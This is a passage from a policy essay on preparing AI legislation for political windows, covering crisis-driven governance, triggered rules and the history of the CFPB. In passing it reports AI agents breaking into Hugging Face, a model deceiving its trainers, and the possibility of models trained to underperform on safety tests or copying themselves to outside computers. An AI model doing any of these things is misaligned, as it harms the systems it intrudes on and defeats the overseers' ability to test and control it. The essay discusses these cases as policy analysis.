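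This evidence is suggestive at best. Politicians choose their words for each audience even when they aren't hiding anything, and an analyst who assumes they hide their opinions can explain any silence. In the basic threshold model, each person who joins makes it easier for the next to join, but in a divided Congress, a Republican may become less willing to support a bill as more Democrats sign it. Concern might then spread through one party without reaching the other.

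ControlAI's campaign could test whether thresholds matter. A growing public list should make signing feel safer, especially when a former Labour MP, Luciana Berger, is leading the effort, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. If thresholds matter, the share of politicians who sign after a briefing should therefore rise as the list grows. The overall rate of 48.5% doesn't show whether this happened.

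### Bernie Sanders and Dave Min

In a November 2025 video caption, Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether AI was inherently bad and answered "Of course not." He wrote that the question was who controlled it and for what purpose. On 3 September 2026 he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He made this call five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation did not cause it.

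These positions are closer than they look, because somebody can accept AI in general and still want to ban superintelligence. Sanders's alarm was not new either. By January 2026 he had said that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people had thought, and Common Dreams describes him as one of the few members who had warned about AI consistently. His emphasis moved from who owns the technology to whether anyone can control it, and he pointed to company leaders who, he said, had acknowledged that they were losing control. The best explanation is that he turned to a different side of the subject and adopted a stronger remedy as a result. It is less likely that he had been hiding his opinion, since he had already voiced both concerns openly.

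Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, moved the other way. At a roundtable early in 2026 he said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians did not prepare for AI. After NOTUS classified him as critical, he sent a statement that began with AI's "tremendous innovation" and then listed its challenges, including huge effects on workers. NOTUS then reclassified him as "mixed".

Min expressed concern about work and the need to prepare in both statements, so he probably did not change his mind. He may have softened his real view to avoid the label, or exaggerated it at the roundtable. Or he may have mentioned the benefits just because a reporter asked for his overall opinion. The last explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but we cannot rule out the others from his public statements.

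A confidential record of what Sanders and Min thought at the time would help show whether their attitudes changed. If Sanders would have supported a ban on superintelligence in November 2025 had anyone asked, only his attention shifted. If he would have opposed it, he changed his mind about the remedy. For Min, confidential answers from around the time of each statement would show whether his view had changed and, if not, which statement was closer to it.

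Members may not trust a promise of confidentiality, so researchers sometimes use a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could cause human extinction". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so they don't have to say whether they agree with the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement.

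The method needs large samples. If answers within each group typically vary by about one statement, a sample of 100 members of Congress would give a margin of error of about 40 percentage points either way, too wide to be useful. Sampling 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 congressional aides would reduce the margin to about 12 points. For members, researchers would do better to question the same members every year and compare their answers with their votes against their party's leaders.

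## Preparing proposals before a window opens

Nobody can predict when politicians' interest in AI will next jump, so people with proposals have to decide how much work to do for an opportunity that may never come. Many of them expect the jump to follow a disaster, but they disagree about whether to base their plans on one.

### Should anyone rely on a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that governments should prepare for an AI crisis because little else will get them to cooperate. The United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China will not let outsiders inspect its companies' models and training methods. Smaller countries fear losing access to the technology. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. When Britain founded its AI institute,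 it promised £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. They conclude that better-designed summits cannot remove these obstacles.

A crisis might prompt governments to act, because it makes inaction more damaging and weakens those who would normally block a decision. But governments then mostly use the institutions they already have, as they did after Chernobyl. In the financial crisis of 2007–08 they worked through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the world's financial system. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for responding.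 The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions but led to few lasting international arrangements, partly because governments disputed the origin of the virus.

Wilkinson and colleagues infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear and it hurts all the major powers about equally. It also helps if the crisis happens in a field where people trust experts and institutions already coordinate. Three hand-picked cases can suggest these conditions but not establish them. The conditions are also hard to meet, since an AI failure that hurt America and China equally, with no argument over the cause, would be unusual.

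Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft treaties in advance and agree on "red lines", meaning risks that nobody may take. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal duties in an emergency, and hotlines between governments like the one between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. They say companies should build in ways to shut their models down, and officials should rehearse for emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach "second-best" to agreeing on rules before anything goes wrong.

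In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht doubts that advocates will be ready for the crisis that actually comes. He compares them to the French officials who responded to German aggression in the 1930s by strengthening the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the border. The officials heeded the warning but prepared for an infantry attack like those of the First World War, and in 1940 German motorised forces went around the line.

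Leicht thinks advocates rarely specify the event they are waiting for, and that it may not unfold as they hope. Safeguards may stop all but determined, well-funded people from misusing a powerful model, so the first visible harm may be very large. Near-misses, such as a test that catches a dangerous model before release, seldom make national news. Job losses may build up too slowly for any one month to stand out. Even a disaster may not be recognized as AI-related. An attack on a power grid would look like the work of skilled hackers, and investigators might take years to trace a pandemic to its source. Politicians pay attention when the harm happens, which may be long before anyone can show that AI caused it.

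The first big shock could also concern something minor, such as a faked video that frightens the stock market. Leicht expects politicians to take sides then and to be harder to persuade later, when a more relevant shock arrives. He therefore wants advocates to get better at quickly tracing harm to AI and to form alliances with groups they have neglected, such as trade unions.

The events of 2026 only partly fit this. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody had to wait years to learn that AI was involved. The wave of attention in 2023 did not prevent a larger one in 2026, though by then the dispute over state laws had hardened. Leicht does not oppose preparation, and a later post in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, is subtitled "Narrow windows worth preparing for".

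In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) objects to counting on disasters at all. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of frontier AI. People in her field often tell her that they "just have to hope for warning shots", meaning smaller disasters that alert the public to a larger danger. She finds this callous and also thinks it would fail.

Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. She imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have stopped following the story, and some don't believe the finding. ChatGPT did work as a warning for Elmore, because she knew enough linguistics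 to see what a fluent machine implied. Within months she had left her job to start PauseAI US. ChatGPT also alarmed many politicians without that background, so people may not need prior understanding to pay attention. But few of those politicians had a remedy in mind, as her third condition requires.

One reader replied that people can hope for "windows of opportunity" without hoping for a disaster. The reader argued that if windows matter, advocates should have finished proposals ready, protect their credibility and build relationships before they need them. Elmore agreed, but thought this preparation would be useless without years of persuading people first.

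All three positions involve preparation, and they differ mainly over what to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues emphasise institutions and texts, Leicht emphasises allies and the ability to trace harm, and Elmore emphasises public understanding. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working on what to do when one comes. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests pursuing several of these paths at once. She notes that governments have their own reasons to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, whatever they think of more extreme risks.

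A proposal also need not depend on a disaster. The Chatham House paper's best example of a ready text is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. American officials led the drafting years before enough governments supported it, and countries adopted it in 2016 without a catastrophe to prompt them. If the drafters had written it for one particular emergency, countries might still not have adopted it.

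### What a prepared proposal contains

An idea can meet all of Kingdon's criteria for survival and still take a year to turn into law. A prepared proposal also includes the details that legislators would otherwise have to work out in a hurry.

The first thing to prepare is statutory text. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm describes how often Congress turns to existing documents in a crisis. The 2008 bank bailout grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. In March 2020, a federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Nine months later, news broke that hackers had entered American agencies through SolarWinds software. Congress drew heavily on the recommendations for a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Even with the recommendations available, Congress took more than a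 year after the news broke to pass the law. The drafters in both cases also had connections inside the government that most advocates lack.

Drafters need stronger and weaker versions of a proposal because they cannot know how much legislators will accept. A window may again prove too small, as Leicht thought the one after ChatGPT was. For frontier AI, the mildest version might require developers to report serious incidents. A stronger one could add outside tests before release, and the strongest could let an agency block a release. If all three use the same definitions, a committee can quickly move from one to another. But opponents may adopt the mildest version as their own offer, much as New York's governor used California's law to weaken a stronger bill. To avoid this, drafters may want to keep the fallback versions private until they need them, though legislators will then be less familiar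 with them.

A proposal should also name the agency that would do the work and its source of funding. The phrase "an independent regulator" does not specify who hires the inspectors or which existing department loses authority. Departments compete over these questions, and the AI bills of September 2026 gave the main role to at least three different departments. Wilkinson and colleagues favour the AI safety institutes because the institutes already test models and have agreements with the leading companies. But an institute with a few dozen testers could not run a licensing system, so the proposal should specify a realistic number of staff and a budget to match.

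Finding sponsors for a bill takes longer than drafting it. A bill needs supporters in both parties if neither can pass it alone, and at least one supporter should sit on the committee that would handle it. gabsherm advises advocates to spend years getting to know congressional staff, because members rely on people they already trust when there is little time. A senator who first hears of a proposal during a crisis will probably ask an aide about it, and the aide's answer may decide whether she reads it.

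The main objections to an AI bill are predictable, so drafters can address them in the bill. If start-ups fear the cost, the bill can apply only to companies above a certain revenue. If companies complain about differing state laws, it can override state rules on the same narrow subject and leave the rest alone. Someone also has to find out beforehand whether each concession would win over an opponent or just weaken the bill.

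Finally, the proposal needs a way to reach a vote. Most bills never get a vote, but Congress has to pass some every year, such as those that fund the government, and members can attach other measures to them. Congress used an annual defence bill to order NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and passed the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks as part of a spending bill. Drafters can prepare by learning the larger bill's deadlines and writing a short version of the proposal that fits its subject. Leaders can remove an attached measure as easily as they add it, so this route suits small provisions better than disputed ones.

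International agreements need similar preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling the main duties and definitions early, and writing the rest as modules that negotiators can choose from once they know what kind of crisis they face. Existing institutions should enforce the agreement where possible. States could discuss a draft in calm times without committing to it. This would save time later, though it would not make China more willing to admit inspectors.

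### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also pass a rule in advance that takes effect only when a stated event occurs. The event might be an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's systems, or a capability, such as a model showing in a test that it can do so. Financial regulators already use something similar. They score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold must hold more capital and accept closer supervision, without a new vote each time.

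Under such a rule for AI, a government institute might test each new frontier model on an agreed set of tasks. If a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there without human help, the institute would have to publish that finding within ten days. The developer would then have to restrict access to the model until outside reviewers had approved its safeguards. The developer could appeal to a court.

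A trigger makes agreement easier among people who disagree about the future. A senator who thinks models will never meet the trigger can vote for the rule, expecting it never to take effect. A trigger also addresses Leicht's point about near-misses, because a worrying test result would have legal consequences even if it never made the news. The writer Gwern objects to the idea of warning shots, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same event is a warning or a bug that someone will soon fix. A trigger settles part of that argument in advance by defining which observation will count.

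It is hard to choose an observation that will work as a trigger. Elmore recalls that people in AI safety used to agree that a model caught deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When researchers at Anthropic reported such behaviour in an experiment, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and nothing happened. A usable trigger therefore has to specify the test, the score and the person who decides. It also has to survive technical change better than the computing threshold in Biden's order did.

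Triggers can fail in other ways. A developer might train a model to do badly on the test, or release a model just below the threshold. An official who wants to avoid a fight with a large company may never declare that the trigger has been met. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to start automatically under defined conditions, limited by courts and public scrutiny to prevent misuse. Automatic rules reduce the risk that an official does nothing, but they increase the harm from a badly chosen test because nobody can easily stop the powers from taking effect. A later legislature can also repeal a dormant rule before it takes effect, when few people would notice.

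### From a magazine article to an agency

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American agency that regulates mortgages, credit cards and other financial products, began as a proposal in a magazine article. In *Unsafe at Any Rate*, published in the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, pointed out that Americans could take out a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of losing their house, but could not buy a toaster with the same chance of burning it down. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods. The new agency would set disclosure rules for lenders, collect data, and review new products before companies could sell them.

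Warren also explained why existing agencies were not doing this. They supervised lenders by company type, and companies with no federal supervision had made 52% of the risky "subprime" mortgages in 2005. Bills to stop the abuses repeatedly failed in committee. She left many details open, including whether the commission should be a new body or part of an existing one.

The New York Times' *Elizabeth Warren Lost Her Dream Job but Gained a Path to 2020* (2019) reports that the magazine's editors promoted the idea to journalists and presidential campaigns. Within weeks, an adviser to John Edwards, a Democratic candidate, told Warren that Edwards was about to endorse it. Even sympathetic members of Congress doubted that it could pass, including Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who later led the effort in the House.

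Then banks began to fail in the autumn of 2008. That November, *Protect Financial Consumers* (Warren and Tyagi, 2008) repeated the toaster comparison for readers of *Harper's*, and *Making Credit Safer* (Bar-Gill and Warren, 2008) made the case to lawyers that year. The Senate majority leader appointed Warren to head the panel that oversaw the bank bailout, and in January 2009 the panel recommended a new regulator. *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (Porter, Draut and colleagues, 2009) reports that members of Congress introduced bills for the commission in both houses in March.

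Those bills did not pass. An overview in *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources*, an August 2009 blog post, lists them as referred to committee, alongside a separate plan from the Obama administration. Frank introduced a bill based on the administration's plan. SourceWatch's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* records that the House merged his bill into a larger financial reform bill, which passed 223 to 202 in December 2009. President Obama signed the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010.

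| Element | Warren's 2007 article | The 2010 law |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An outline of powers | A full section of the Dodd-Frank Act |
| Agency | A commission, new or inside an existing agency | A bureau inside the Federal Reserve System, with one director |
| Budget | Not specified | Money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget |
| Answer to opponents | Honest lenders would gain from fair rules | Banks with under $10 billion in assets exempt from some requirements |
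| Vehicle | None | A large bill that Democratic leaders were determined to pass |

Before the crisis, Warren had a clear diagnosis, a memorable comparison of loans to toasters and a rough design, but no statutory text. Critics improved the design while it was still easy to change. Katherine Porter, another law professor, argued in May 2009 that loans were less like toasters than like drugs, which can help one person and ruin another, and she wanted lenders to test loans in trials. Congress adopted neither Porter's trials nor Warren's review of products before sale, but it gave the bureau broad powers to write and enforce rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)* describes.

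The concession to smaller banks shows why supporters of a proposal need to have an answer to opponents ready. Frank offered it to win over the community bankers' trade group. Consumer advocates were dismayed until Warren endorsed it, and they had reason to trust her judgement of what the agency could do without. By then, a coalition of unions and consumer groups and some of the president's closest advisers also supported her.

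It is hard to say how much Warren affected the result. After such a crisis, a Democratic president and Congress would probably have passed some financial reform without her. But she recalled hearing from congressional staff that the president's senior economic officials had offered to drop the agency in return for other concessions. If so, the agency needed a determined advocate. The law came almost two years after the worst of the crisis, so the window stayed open far longer than the 45 days it took to pass the PATRIOT Act. An author who started writing in late 2008 might also have been in time. As with the other famous cases, people remember Warren's article because it succeeded.

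### A rough calculation

Simple arithmetic can show when such work is worthwhile, although all the inputs here are assumed. Let *p* be the chance that a window opens in a given year, and *q* the chance that a proposal becomes law if one does. The chance of adoption in one year is *pq*, and over *n* years it is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

Suppose a window opens in 30% of years, and that when one does, a prepared proposal has a 10% chance of adoption and an unprepared one has a 1% chance. The prepared proposal then has a 3% chance of adoption each year (0.30 × 0.10) and about an 8.7% chance over three years (1 − 0.97³). The unprepared proposal has a 0.3% chance each year and about a 0.9% chance over three years.

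| Assumed yearly chance of a window | Adopted within three years if prepared | If unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Preparation raises the chance of adoption about tenfold in both rows, but that adds almost 8 percentage points in the first row and just over 1 in the second. If the drafting and meetings cost $2 million over the three years, each additional law costs about $26 million in the first case and $150 million in the second. Either amount might be worth spending on a law that prevented a catastrophe, but not on one that changed little. Even in the better case, the prepared proposal fails more than nine times in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence that the work was a mistake.

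The yearly chance of a window depends on what counts as one. American attention to AI jumped twice between late 2022 and late 2026, which suggests a chance near 50% if every jump counts. But neither jump had led to a federal law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the chance of a window wide enough for such a law may be much lower. More serious incidents or a change in control of Congress would raise that chance, while a president determined to veto new rules would lower it.

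Advocates can also try to open a window themselves. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. Success depends on the chance that a window opens multiplied by the chance that a usable proposal is ready. Doubling either has almost the same effect, so it is better to work on whichever is easier to double. That favours drafting while nobody has a usable text and persuasion once several good ones exist.

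The 10% figure is the most doubtful input. Every AI bill introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024 had a text, but only a little over 1% became law. The 10% figure therefore assumes that sponsors, a budget and a legislative vehicle make a large difference, which is plausible but has not been measured. The stalled bills of September 2026 provide little evidence either way, because four proposals that each had an independent 10% chance would all fail about two times in three. If preparation only doubled the chance of passage, from 5% to 10%, the chance over three years would be 8.7% with preparation and 4.4% without it.

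Other assumptions affect the answer less. If nobody updates the draft and its odds halve each year, the 8.7% falls to about 5.2%. If Leicht is right that only the first shock counts, the 8.7% falls to 6.6%, because the proposal gets one attempt instead of up to three. The formula also ignores what happens after adoption, and a law with a 30% chance of early repeal is worth correspondingly less.

### How preparation goes wrong

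Even a well-drafted bill can be too focused on the last crisis. A bill written after the Hugging Face breach, for example, might restrict agents that break into computers but do nothing about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Drafters can catch this problem early by applying the text to several imagined incidents and asking what each agency would have to do the next morning. If the bill covers only one of the incidents, it is too narrow.

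Some organisations run such exercises as games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Policy in the games was usually slow and reactive, and the facilitators concluded that proposals should suit a wide range of events. The games are weak evidence that real policy would be slow, because players' choices reflect their own expectations more than the behaviour of real governments. But a game is an easy way to find mistakes in a proposal, such as a bill that names the wrong agency.

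It also helps if a proposal allows for failures that nobody can yet explain. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes how NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find and correct the fault after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1. Developers often cannot explain an AI system's behaviour as precisely. A law that requires companies to preserve their records and open them to investigators may therefore be more useful than one that prescribes a repair.

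Haste is another danger, and having a text ready can make it worse. The Treasury's three-page bailout proposal would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress had time to object and added oversight, including the panel that Warren went on to lead. Members had much less time to read the PATRIOT Act before voting on it. The warning signs appear well before a vote: nobody outside the drafting team has criticised the text, nobody has estimated its cost, and it grants powers with no expiry date or right of appeal. Publishing a draft in a quiet period exposes it to the kind of criticism Porter made of Warren's, though it also lets opponents read it.

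Those opponents may already have a better-prepared text. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending, and notes that bodies that once brought safety experts into government have closed or lost authority. Industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. An advocate is falling behind when congressional staff ask her to comment on an industry draft instead of asking for her own, or when industry's definitions appear in bills by members she thought were allies. She can still offer amendments, but to a text that industry wrote.

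The last way a proposal can fail is after it has been adopted. The CFPB's designers funded it through the Federal Reserve so that hostile members of Congress could not cut its annual budget, and by 2017 it had recovered $12 billion for consumers. But almost no Republicans had voted for it, and the Trump administration later tried to halt its funding. Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, reported in September that a federal judge had found the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional, as two other judges had before. In June an appeals court had blocked a plan to dismiss about two-thirds of the staff at once, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026).

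The statute gave the bureau's defenders grounds to sue, which Biden's executive order on AI could not have done. But lawsuits take months, and an agency can lose good staff while it waits for a ruling. A proposal is vulnerable to the same treatment if it depends on one president's signature, one party's votes or money that Congress must renew every year. Drafters can see all three weaknesses in the draft, and support from the other party is the hardest to add later. They may do better to accept a weaker rule that some likely opponents will vote for than a stronger one that the next administration will dismantle.
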